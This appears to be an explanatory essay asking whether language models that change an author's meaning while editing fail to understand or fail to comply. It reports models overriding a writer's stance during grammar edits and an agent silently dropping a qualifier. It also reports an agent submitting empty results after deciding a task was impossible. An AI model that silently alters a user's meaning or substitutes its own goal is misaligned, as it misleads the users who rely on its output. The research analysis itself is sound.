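# When Language Models Change an Author's Meaning: Failure to Understand or Failure to Comply?

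## How a rewriting model can lose an author's meaning

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it. Over a billion people use them, most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). A typical user pastes in a draft, asks the model to correct the grammar, polish the style or shorten the text, and expects the same message back in better words.

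When a language model rewrites a text, the new version sometimes argues for something else, or for the same thing with more or less confidence than the author had. An author's meaning is what the author intended a reader to take from the text. A meaning preservation failure is a rewritten text that conveys something different when the author did not ask for the change. It is unclear why these failures happen. A model might be unable to represent what the author meant or to express it in a new text (a capability failure), or it might represent the meaning well enough while some other disposition from its training determines what it writes (an alignment failure). Greater capability should fix the first kind of failure but may not fix the second.

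### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

One essay that Abdulhai and colleagues studied weighed the pros and cons of self-driving cars. Its writer concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. The researchers asked a language model to revise only the essay's grammar. The model reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and dropped "perhaps".

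Confusion could explain this. The order of the nouns around "outweigh" affects the meaning, and here the verb is also negated. A model that loses track of which noun belongs on which side might replace "perks" with "benefits" and "cons" with "drawbacks", as an editor would, but put them in the wrong order. Human writers make the same mistake. If so, the model dropped "perhaps" because it failed to recognize how much the word mattered to the meaning.

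The model may also have correctly identified the writer's opposition to self-driving cars but still written a sentence in favour of them, because its training left it with a tendency to write warmly about new technology. A tendency to write crisp, confident sentences would then explain the missing "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues report that model edits across the whole set of essays shifted towards support for self-driving cars, which is what a tendency to favour new technology would produce. But the reversed sentence would look the same if the model had misunderstood the writer.

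### What there is to lose

The example has several layers of meaning. The claim is the proposition, here about how the perks compare with the cons. The stance is whether the writer is for, against or neutral on the question, and how strongly. Certainty is how sure the writer says they are, expressed here mainly by "perhaps". Tone is how the writer addresses the reader.

A rewrite can damage one layer of meaning and leave the others alone. Another writer in the same collection ended by saying that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". Given the grammar instruction, gpt-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, made them "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help", and only "in the near term". The stance is still against the cars, but the claim covers less time and the writer sounds less sure, whereas the loss of "perhaps" in the earlier example increased certainty.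 The same draft opened by calling it "cool" not to have to pay attention while driving. The model changed this to "sounds appealing", which alters the tone and hardly corrects the grammar.

The philosopher Paul Grice drew the underlying distinction between what a sentence means in general and what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates speaker meaning with a wordless example, in which a driver flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention. Grice's early account of speaker meaning consists of these three nested intentions.

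Speakers routinely mean more than their words do. Grice called one kind of extra meaning a conversational implicature, which a hearer works out from the way something was said. If someone is low on petrol and a companion replies that there is a station around the corner, the companion implies that the station is open, although no part of the sentence means that. The companion can cancel the implication by adding that they don't know whether it is open. Another of the encyclopedia's examples is "He has not been convicted of a crime yet", which in many contexts hints that a conviction is coming.

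An editing model can change what a sentence implies without changing its literal content. If it deletes "yet" as a needless word, the sentence is still true in the same circumstances but loses its insinuation. Adding a qualification can cancel an implication the writer wanted. A sentence-by-sentence comparison of the literal content of the draft and the rewrite would miss both changes. Grice's view also makes the writer's intention the standard, but researchers usually have only the draft to judge it by.

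### How a language model produces a rewrite

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates every token's list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. In a model that handles the example correctly, the hidden states around "outweigh" would reflect that "not" preceded it and that "perks" was its subject.

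The model uses the last token's hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

A language model asked for a grammar edit normally writes a whole new text with the draft in view, rather than correcting the draft in place. Each "perhaps" in the draft survives only if the model generates it again, when other tokens are also plausible in that position. The author's meaning can therefore be lost in two ways. The model's hidden states may never contain it, or they may contain it but something else may determine which tokens the model produces. Researchers can look for the meaning in the hidden states with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from those states.

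The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant by training it first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

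Both stages of training can make a rewrite depart from its source. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that pretraining reinforces the dominant patterns in the data, and that the later stage shapes outputs to the preferences of a limited set of annotators. A related review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), collects evidence that reinforcement learning improves coherence and instruction following but reduces stylistic variety. This work shows why a model may not preserve an author's wording even when it has kept track of the meaning, but it doesn't show that the model has lost track of the meaning.

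### Three models and 86 essays

The reversed sentence comes from the part of the Abdulhai study most relevant to editing, which uses essays written before the tools existed. Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022) collected these essays for *ArgRewrite V.2* from 86 people, mostly students, recruited at two universities in Pittsburgh. Everyone read the same article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars, then wrote an op-ed for or against them. The instructions said that good op-eds keep a clear position and address a counter-argument. Each writer then received personal feedback from an expert and wrote a second draft.

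That second draft makes the collection useful because it records how the author revised the text without a model. Abdulhai and colleagues, who date the essays to 2021, gave the first drafts to gpt-5-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Anthropic's claude-haiku. They asked for five kinds of edit, with and without the expert's feedback: a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar edit, a completion and an expansion.

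The clearest example in this comparison is an essay on self-driving cars whose first draft took no clear position on policy. In revision, the writer and gpt-5-mini added nearly opposite positions. The first draft began with a car accident that injured several of the writer's friends, went through the arguments on both sides, and ended with the writer wary of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. In the second draft, the writer argued that society should not popularise them. When asked for a general revision of the first draft, gpt-5-mini kept the unwillingness to buy one but concluded, "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology".

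The models changed word choice more than human writers did. The researchers measured this across the collection by comparing how often each word occurs before and after an edit, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a score that is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical. Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by claude-haiku, the model that distorted least, averaged 0.476, and many of gpt-5-mini's passed 0.7. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and raised the share of adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent, while human writers typically changed any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. The models also used more emotional words, both positive and negative.

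To compare meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to whole texts so that texts about similar things receive similar lists. The researchers reduced these lists to points on a two-dimensional map and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for the writers' own revisions were short and pointed in all directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and ran roughly parallel, towards a region that no human essay occupied. The researchers conclude that models shift meaning more than people do, even in a grammar edit.

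That claim depends partly on what the instructions were. Even the "minimal" prompt was an instruction to rewrite the essay and keep a similar word count. The completion prompt described the draft as only a first paragraph. Completion and expansion both require new content, so adding it is not in itself a failure. Expert feedback on an essay's argument also fits poorly with a request for grammar corrections. The grammar edit without feedback is the clearest test, and grammar edits changed the essays much less. On one version of the map, gpt-5-mini's grammar edits shifted the essays by about 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for its minimal edits. Yet the edit that reversed the perks and cons was a grammar edit.

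### Neutral essays about money

The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 100 native English speakers living in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them could use a language model. Many of the 55 hardly used it, so the researchers separated people who relied heavily on the model from those who ignored it or only asked it for information. They then had another model, gpt-4o, label each essay as for, against or neutral.

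The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without access. If 30 in 100 essays were neutral without the model, for example, about 51 in 100 would be neutral with heavy use. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but reported about the same satisfaction as everyone else. People who used the model only for information wrote essays similar to the control group's.

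Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions. They may well be right, but the study's design cannot establish this. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and people with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them. The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing habits but not opinions about money, so the essays cannot be compared with participants' earlier views. The reported statistics also imply that there were only about 26 heavy users.

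A third dataset consists of about 18,000 peer reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference, half written by people and half by models. The people and models stressed different criteria, and the models gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. This finding is about delegated judgement, since there was no human draft whose meaning the models could have changed.

### What the instruments can and cannot detect

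Much of the case so far relies on embeddings, as does the best-known evidence against it. Researchers usually compare two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they diverge. This is closer to a measure of shared topic and wording than of shared meaning, though people often treat it as the latter.

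In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One test instruction was to withhold a study drug from any participant who reported chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" left a similarity of 0.96, and the edit passed the check. All 56 of the meaning-breaking edits that Frias tried passed. Weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", were among the edits the software handled worst, and they are similar to deleting a "perhaps". In a smaller demonstration in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences even raised their similarity, from 0.96 to 0.98.

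Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word, so a similarity score that follows wording will often rate the reversal as closer to the original. Frias tested only small collections of sentences and found that some embedding models do separate reversals from paraphrases when the amount of shared wording is held equal. Embeddings therefore sometimes contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but an ordinary similarity score doesn't isolate it.

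The length of an arrow on the map of self-driving-car essays does not reliably show how much the argument changed. An arrow may be long because the rewrite uses formal vocabulary and drops pronouns, even if the argument is intact, while a rewrite that reverses the conclusion may produce a short one. The parallel arrows are good evidence that the models change very different essays in a similar way, but they do not show that the shared change is a change of stance.

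A model acting as judge addresses the question more directly, because it can be asked what position an essay takes. Its labels still need checking against human readers, because it may make the same mistakes as the models it is judging. Trusting gpt-4o to tell a neutral essay from a committed one also assumes that at least one language model can recognize an author's stance.

### Does the core content survive?

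Sourati and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models preserve a text's core content when they polish it but make its style more uniform. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them under neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text". These models are now several generations old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Across the datasets, rewriting reduced the variance of a composite measure of writing complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, meaning the texts became more alike in complexity.

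The evidence that meaning survived comes from similarity scores and human ratings. Cosine similarity between original and rewrite exceeded 0.95 in 87 per cent of cases. "Administer the study drug" would also have scored above 0.95, at least with the different embedding model that Frias tested. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of texts and rated how similar the information was, averaging 2.97 out of 3. Human reading is the right kind of check, but all 20 pairs were Reddit stories, and fiction rarely takes a position that an editor could reverse. The top rating also allowed for minor differences, and a reader might well count a lost "perhaps" in a story as one.

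Another result from the same work suggests that more than style was at stake. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict personal traits from writing, including the party of members of the US Congress from their speeches. After a model had rewritten the speeches, the classifiers tended to label the speakers as Democrats, even when they were Republicans. The classifiers predict party without interpreting a speech's argument, so the shift may come entirely from vocabulary. Still, a listener who mistakes a Republican for a Democrat has drawn a conclusion from the text that its author did not intend.

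The two studies are easier to reconcile than their headline findings suggest. A rewrite probably preserves most of a draft's content, such as its topic, facts and order of events. But stance and certainty often depend on a few small words, and similarity scores are least sensitive to those words. A model has few chances to get them wrong in stories and abstracts, but many in op-eds.

### Two labels for one problem

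Abdulhai and colleagues describe the problem as both a "capability deficiency" and a "misalignment". In their abstract, "misalignment" has its everyday sense, a mismatch between the benefit people see in AI and its effect on their writing. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, the conference version of the study, uses the word in the same way. In their discussion, they write that models are unable to infer and preserve what users want, which is a claim about ability. They also suggest that training on human approval may reward text that most people find convincing, a written equivalent of clickbait, and a tendency to write such text would be a disposition.

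They say that models have "no inherent incentive or mechanism" for maintaining the user's intended meaning, but lacking an incentive is very different from lacking a mechanism. They didn't test whether a model that reversed an essay's argument had recognized that argument.

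## Failing to understand and failing to comply, defined

To find out whether a model recognised an argument before reversing it, researchers need definitions that distinguish failing to understand from failing to comply. The best definitions to start from come from research on computer code, where mistakes are easier to identify than in an essay.

### A definition from buggy code

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They wanted to detect problems that would not improve, and might even get worse, as models became more capable. In an appendix, they set out conditions that are enough to make a model misaligned with its user's intent:

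- The model outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A.
- The model is capable of outputting A instead.
- The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

They use "capable" broadly. A model is capable of a task if a better prompt, a little extra training or a direct change to its internals would bring the ability out by drawing on something the model already has. It is also capable of a task if it can do another task that requires it. For example, a model that reliably answers questions about which side an essay takes must be capable of working out the essay's stance.

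The researchers applied these conditions to 158 programming problems. Before each problem they placed three solved examples, which were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one count. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Since Codex did better after the correct examples, it could evidently write better code than it did after the buggy ones, and the researchers concluded that it was misaligned.

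They did not test one step of that argument, whether Codex could tell a request for correct code from a request for buggy code. They assumed that a little training would teach it to do so. They also considered whether the buggy examples might have hurt the model's performance just by being unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to matter much because public code is full of similar bugs. In a footnote, they concede that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

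One of those problems is serious for editing because the conditions concern what a model can do in general, while explaining a reversed sentence requires knowing what happened on that occasion. Suppose a model handles "outweigh" correctly in 99 drafts and swaps the nouns in the hundredth. It could have written the faithful sentence, and it can tell a request for grammar corrections from a request to argue the other side. It therefore meets all the conditions for misalignment, even though the swap may have been only a slip.

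A definition that avoids this result has to mention the cause of the error. A capability failure occurs because the model cannot represent the author's meaning or cannot carry it into a new text. In an alignment failure, the model represents the meaning and could preserve it, but a competing disposition causes the error. A disposition here is a trained tendency to favour some outputs over others, and it implies no feelings or conscious aims.

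### Knowing something and showing it

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, what a person knows, and performance, how the person uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" makes an error of performance, because they know the past tense of "swim", while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language lacks competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines.

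Psychologists distinguish the two kinds of failure by changing the test. Babies who drop their toys may not understand gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. In a test that only requires looking, babies stare longer at objects that appear to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Changing the test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

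*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has had only pretraining and cannot answer a psychological test in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show the relevant competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more generally that an isolated failure rarely rules out an ability. By this standard, a model that reverses a comparison in one sentence has given only weak evidence that it cannot follow comparisons.

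Capability and alignment failures do not correspond exactly to missing competence and poor performance. The speaker who said "swimmed" did not prefer the wrong form. Performance can fall short of competence because of a slip or because something else got in the way. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a bilingual child who struggles with a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other interfere, and argues that competing mechanisms can similarly mask a language model's competence. The competence–performance distinction therefore helps to show that a model can work out what the writer meant, but it does not explain why the model wrote something else.

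### What a model would do if it tried

Saying that a model "could have" preserved the meaning also requires a definition of ability. Philosophers have analysed ability in terms of trying since the early twentieth century. On the simplest version of this conditional analysis, someone is able to do something if they would do it if they tried.

The idea of trying is awkward to apply to a language model, but we can say in a weaker sense that a model tries to preserve a writer's meaning when that aim best explains what it wrote. It is able to preserve that meaning if there is some combination of prompt and method of choosing tokens with which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

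Researchers can test whether a model is trying to preserve the writer's comparison by changing the draft. A model that is trying should reverse its own comparison if they swap "perks" and "cons", but keep it the same if they add a spelling mistake. A model that favours the technology in every version is doing something other than preserving the writer's view, so its errors are poor evidence of how well it would preserve that view if it tried. Researchers can therefore separate how often a model tries from how often it succeeds when it tries. Post-training can greatly change the first while barely affecting the second.

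The test has limits. Almost any change to a draft should change something in the rewrite, so researchers have to compare the stance of the outputs rather than their exact wording. Two different aims can also produce the same text in every case researchers check.

A model that never tries is a problem for the conditional analysis. Someone with a severe fear of spiders might pick one up easily if they tried, yet be unable to try. Similarly, after training, a model might not try to keep a pessimistic conclusion under any prompt. On the conditional analysis, it may still have the ability to keep the conclusion, but no user could benefit from that ability. It is unclear whether such a model has a bad disposition or has lost a capability.

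### Five ways to lose a meaning

Suppose a writer asks a model to polish an essay against self-driving cars, and the polished version is less critical of them. At least five different failures could produce that result.

The model may never encode the writer's stance. For example, it may lose track of a negation in a long sentence, so its hidden states don't reflect that the writer opposes the cars.

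The model may encode the writer's opposition in its hidden states for the draft but not use that information when computing the new conclusion. It then writes a typical ending for an essay on the subject.

In an override, the model encodes the stance, which influences the output, but another signal influences it more. The other signal could be a tendency to sound positive about technology, or to write the kind of balanced conclusion that human raters liked during training.

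The model may understand the essay but misread the request. It takes "polish" to mean "soften", as a colleague might if asked to polish an angry email. It then makes the essay milder because it thinks the writer wants that.

Finally, the model may slip. It encodes the author's stance, interprets the request correctly and usually produces a faithful text, but this time it happens to choose a wrong word early in a sentence, and the rest of the sentence follows from that word.

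Two of the five are easy to classify. Never encoding the stance is a capability failure, and overriding it is an alignment failure.

It can still be hard to say what counts as a disposition in an override. "The benefits outweigh the drawbacks" is a stock phrase, and pretraining could make a model more likely to use it whatever the subject. Chen and colleagues would probably count this as misalignment. They thought Codex was better described as trying to continue text in the manner of its training data than as trying to help. A learned preference for familiar wording fits the definition of a disposition, but it shouldn't be described as a preference for self-driving cars. The disposition should also show up in other drafts, because otherwise researchers could invent one to explain any error.

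Slips count as failures of capability if capability means being able to carry the meaning into a new text reliably. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates two sources of error in a similar way. Errors from bias are consistent, as if the model were pursuing the wrong objective, while errors from variance differ from one attempt to the next, and trying again often fixes them. Slips are errors of variance. They may not disappear as models improve, since the same paper finds that larger and more capable models are often less consistent. A consistent error is not always a sign of a disposition, because a model that misunderstands "do not outweigh" every time will keep making the same error without favouring either side.

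A case where the model encodes the writer's stance but does not use it is more debatable. If a different prompt or a little training would connect the stance to the output, then the model was "capable" in Chen and colleagues' broad sense, and the failure would be misalignment under their conditions. It is better to treat it as a capability failure, because no competing tendency overrides the writer's view and the remedy is to get the model to use the stance it already encodes. In practice, though, researchers may conclude that there was no competing tendency only because they failed to find one.

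### When the model misreads the request

People disagree most about misread requests, partly because they use "alignment" in different ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, published in 2026, distinguishes harms caused by misdirected competence from those caused by incompetence. Worries about AI systems taking over are always about competence, but a system can fall short of some other ideals of alignment for either reason.

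Research on software agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) shows that failing to understand and failing to comply can be hard to tell apart. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes the requirements a user states, those an agent infers and those the task really has. In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the payment has usually gone through despite the timeout, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

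The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models received a partial instruction instead of a full one. In most of the failures, the models used the available evidence poorly rather than carrying out a good plan badly. Liu and colleagues describe the models as lacking an ability, but they call that ability "outcome alignment".

A clearer request can help show whether an editing model misunderstood the writer or failed to comply. The writer can ask it to fix the language and leave the position exactly as it is. If the model still softens the essay, a misreading of "polish" does not fully explain the change, and it is more likely that the model overrode the request. If it complies, the model was able to follow the request and had guessed wrongly about what the writer wanted.

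When a model guesses that a writer who asks for polish wants a milder text, it may be making an honest mistake, since some writers do want that. But training may also have taught the model to assume that users want whatever its raters preferred. That assumption is a disposition, and it determines the output even though the model represents the writer's meaning. There is no agreement on whether this is a failure to understand or a failure to comply, so reporting that the model misread the request is more informative than choosing either label.

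### Testing the definitions on two failures

The grammar edit that reversed the perks and cons of self-driving cars almost certainly meets Chen and colleagues' conditions. The writer would have preferred a faithful sentence, and a current model can surely write one and tell a grammar correction from a change of argument. But the edit would also meet these conditions if the model had swapped two nouns by accident. If the definition includes the cause, the edit's classification remains uncertain, because the model may have failed to encode the comparison, failed to use it, overridden it or slipped. The model is unlikely to have misread the request, because "fix the grammar" can hardly mean "reverse the conclusion".

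The lost "perhaps" may have a different cause from the reversal, so a single edited sentence can contain two kinds of failure. A model could plausibly interpret a request for better grammar as permission to remove hedges, which many style guides discourage.

A second test case comes from *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 300 software and database tasks with gaps or contradictions in the instructions and let them ask a simulated human questions. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was asked to find mentorship badges, but it dropped "mentorship" without saying so and searched for badges of any kind.

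The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, sort more than 3,600 failures into problems with tool use, logic and alignment, based on traces of the agents' reasoning and actions. The dropped qualifier appears under alignment. Trinh and colleagues define an alignment failure as one in which the agent pursues the wrong objective or makes up information. Searching for any badge is the wrong objective, so this failure fits their definition.

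The label "alignment failure" does not fit this case if it means that the agent represented the request but something else determined its action. Trinh and colleagues add that the agent "does not recognize this as a deviation", which, taken literally, sounds more like lost information or a slip. The case for an override would be stronger if the agent had first noted that the user wanted mentorship badges and then searched for all badges anyway.

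An agent might do that because the researchers deliberately left some of the benchmark's terms undefined. One task asks for "overcrowded" schools, although neither the instructions nor the database defines the term. If "mentorship" was one of these terms, the agent may have found no way to apply it, and a tendency to deliver some answer may have kept it from asking what the term meant. That would be an override, but a model that lost track of the word halfway through a long task would run the same search.

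The judge's labels agreed closely from one run to the next, with a kappa of 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Because a judge can repeat the same mistake, the researchers' hand checks of random subsets, which found no systematic disagreement, are better evidence that it applied the categories as intended. Even when applied as intended, the categories group failures by what the agent pursued, regardless of why. This affects many of the labels, because redefining the goal at the outset accounted for between half and three-quarters of each of the four models' alignment failures in the database tasks.

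Other failures in the same collection fit the label better. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly that a task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Its trace contains the recognition that is missing from the "mentorship" example.

Even explicit statements in a trace need careful interpretation. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) studied models that failed to adapt when a change of context altered the consequences of an action. Ten of the eleven models acknowledged the new context in every trace analysed, but the researchers caution that this does not establish that a model understood it. Many failures, however, occurred after a model had correctly predicted the new consequences. A correct prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than an acknowledgement, which a model can produce by repeating the prompt.

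### What each failure predicts

The five failures can produce the same text, but they should produce different results in further tests. Researchers can ask the model in a separate conversation what the writer believes, tell it explicitly to keep the writer's position and degree of certainty, or request the same rewrite many times. With access to the model's internals, they can also train a probe to read the stance from its hidden states, or steer the model by adding a chosen direction to those states as it writes.

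Another option is to give the model the information it may have missed. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process more than text, compares how often a model completes a step unaided with how often it does so when given correct answers to the earlier steps. Suppose an editing model preserves the writer's stance in 60 per cent of rewrites, and in 95 per cent when the prompt states that stance. Most of its failures would seem to come from not recognising the stance. But stating the stance also hints that it matters, and that hint alone might stop the model from overriding it.

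If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails *K* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is close to 3/*K*, the upper bound used in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026). If 128 rewrites all lose the stance, the true success rate is therefore probably below about 2.3 per cent. That bound applies only to the prompt used, and a strong override could produce the failures as easily as a missing ability could. A few successes are also hard to interpret, since a model that guesses between "for" and "against" will be right half the time.

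The predictions below describe clear examples of each failure, but real cases will often be mixed. A model may also fail to use what it has encoded when answering a direct question, because the answer is itself an output.

| What went wrong | Questioning | Explicit instruction | Repeated sampling | Probing | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never encodes the stance | Wrong or at chance about the writer's view | Little help unless it states the view | Failures persist, apart from lucky guesses | No readable stance at any layer | A push towards faithfulness does little; adding the missing stance may help |
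| The model encodes the stance but does not use it | Right if the question draws on the encoded stance | Helps if it prompts the model to use the stance | Failures persist under the same prompt | Stance readable in the draft but weak or absent where the model writes its conclusion | Adding the stance where the model writes restores it |
| Another signal overrides the stance | Right about the writer's view | Reduces the failure, but a strong rival may still win | Errors lean the same way, with some faithful versions | Stance readable even as the model writes against it | Weakening the rival signal restores the stance; strengthening it brings the failure back |
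| The model misreads the request | Right about the writer's view, wrong about the edit the writer wants | A clearer request largely fixes it | The same misreading recurs, or readings vary if the request is ambiguous | Stance readable, along with a mistaken reading of the task | Changing the encoded request corrects the edit |
| The model slips | Right about both, and often able to spot the error | Little effect beyond encouraging care | Most versions are faithful and the errors are scattered | Stance readable, perhaps briefly lost near the error | No single direction reliably removes the errors |

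## Why the output alone cannot settle the question

Collecting more rewrites does not by itself show which failure occurred. If an editing model deletes "perhaps" from every one of ten thousand drafts, it could be a skilled editor that favours confident prose, or it could be trying to preserve the writer's meaning but treating "perhaps" as an empty word because it does not understand hedges.

### Two editors with the same record

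Suppose the model only ever edits two kinds of sentence, one with "perhaps" and one without.

| Draft | Rewrite | Skilled editor that favours confidence | Hedge-blind editor that aims at fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps America is not ready." | "America is not ready." | Reads the doubt and removes it | Sees no doubt, so the shorter sentence seems faithful |
| "America is not ready." | "America is not ready." | Keeps a sentence that is already confident | Keeps a sentence that is already faithful |

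The two editors edit every sentence the same way, so we could not tell them apart from a longer record. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to repair the model. It would not help to teach the confident editor what hedges mean, since it already understands them, or to urge the hedge-blind editor to be faithful, since it is already trying to be.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do, which is difficult because people often act against their own interests. In their set-up, a policy π gives the agent's action in every possible state. A reward function *R* gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1. A planner *p*, which contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias,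 turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

For an editor, the state is the draft and the request, and the action is the rewrite. Suppose a confidence reward gives 1 to any sentence without a hedge and 0 to any sentence with one, and a fidelity reward gives 1 to a sentence as certain as the draft and 0 to any other. The skilled planner picks the rewrite that scores highest for the actual draft, while the hedge-blind planner picks the one that would score highest if the draft contained no hedge. The skilled planner with the confidence reward and the hedge-blind planner with the fidelity reward then have the same policy, which is to write every sentence without a hedge.

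The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π, which proves the theorem. The observer is assumed to know already what the agent would do in every state, so watching for longer could not help identify the reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

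Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. To show that this does not work for planners and rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann use three pairs that fit any behaviour at all:

- An indifferent planner *k*, which returns π whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero for everything. This editor deletes hedges without favouring any outcome.
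- A greedy planner *g*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward function *w* that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. This editor favours exactly what it produces.
- The reversed planner −*g*, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with −*w*. This editor disfavours exactly what it produces and is perfectly incompetent.

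If a goal and a way of pursuing it together fit an editor's output, reversing both also fits, because the two reversals cancel out. An editor that competently tries to preserve the author's meaning therefore produces the same output as one that tries to distort it but gets everything backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity *K* of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a compatible pair (*p*, *R*) can produce the policy π with a few more instructions that apply the planner to the reward, so *K*(π) is at most *K*(*p*, *R*) plus a small constant. A program that produces the policy can build the indifferent pair (*k*, 0) with a few more instructions, so *K*(*k*, 0) is at most *K*(π) plus another small constant. The indifferent pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than any other compatible pair, including the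 true one. The same reasoning applies to the greedy pair and its reversal.

A preference for simplicity therefore cannot rule out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would favour them, because a realistic account of a person's biases has to record a lot of detail. The size of the constants also depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the true pair is very short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

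In the two-sentence example, the skilled editor that favours confidence is the greedy pair, because its reward gives 1 to exactly what the editor does. Any regular error can be described as an aim in this way, so a supposed disposition must also show up in other drafts. If the editor deletes "probably" and "I think" as well, a single preference for confident prose is a simpler and better explanation than three unrelated failures to understand, but a general inability to read expressions of doubt is just as simple.

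### Belief and desire

Philosophers have long faced the same problem in explaining human action. Donald Davidson explained actions by pairing a belief with a desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because they want the light on and believe the switch will turn it on. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) describes a choice as the result of two unknowns: how likely the person thinks each outcome is and how much they value it.

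One of his examples is a climber who wants to see into the next valley. The harder mountain guarantees the view, but the easier one might not provide it. Let the easier climb be worth 1 with the view and 0 without it, and let the harder climb be worth some amount *v* in between. A climber who thinks the easier mountain will provide the view with probability *q* should choose it if *q* is greater than *v*, so from that choice we can infer only that *q* is greater than *v*. If *v* is 0.5, the climber thinks the easier mountain is more likely than not to provide the view, but if *v* is 0.1, they may think it quite unlikely.

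The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate what a person believes from what they want, using only their choices. Someone who prefers tea to coffee might be offered two bets. One gives them tea if an event happens and coffee if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. If they have no preference between the bets, they must think the event is as likely as not. Once that belief is known, their choices among further bets on the same event show how strongly they want various things, and we can use the strength of those desires to work out their other beliefs. The method assumes that the person's choices form a rational pattern. Someone who always took the worse bet would appear to want the opposite of what they wanted.

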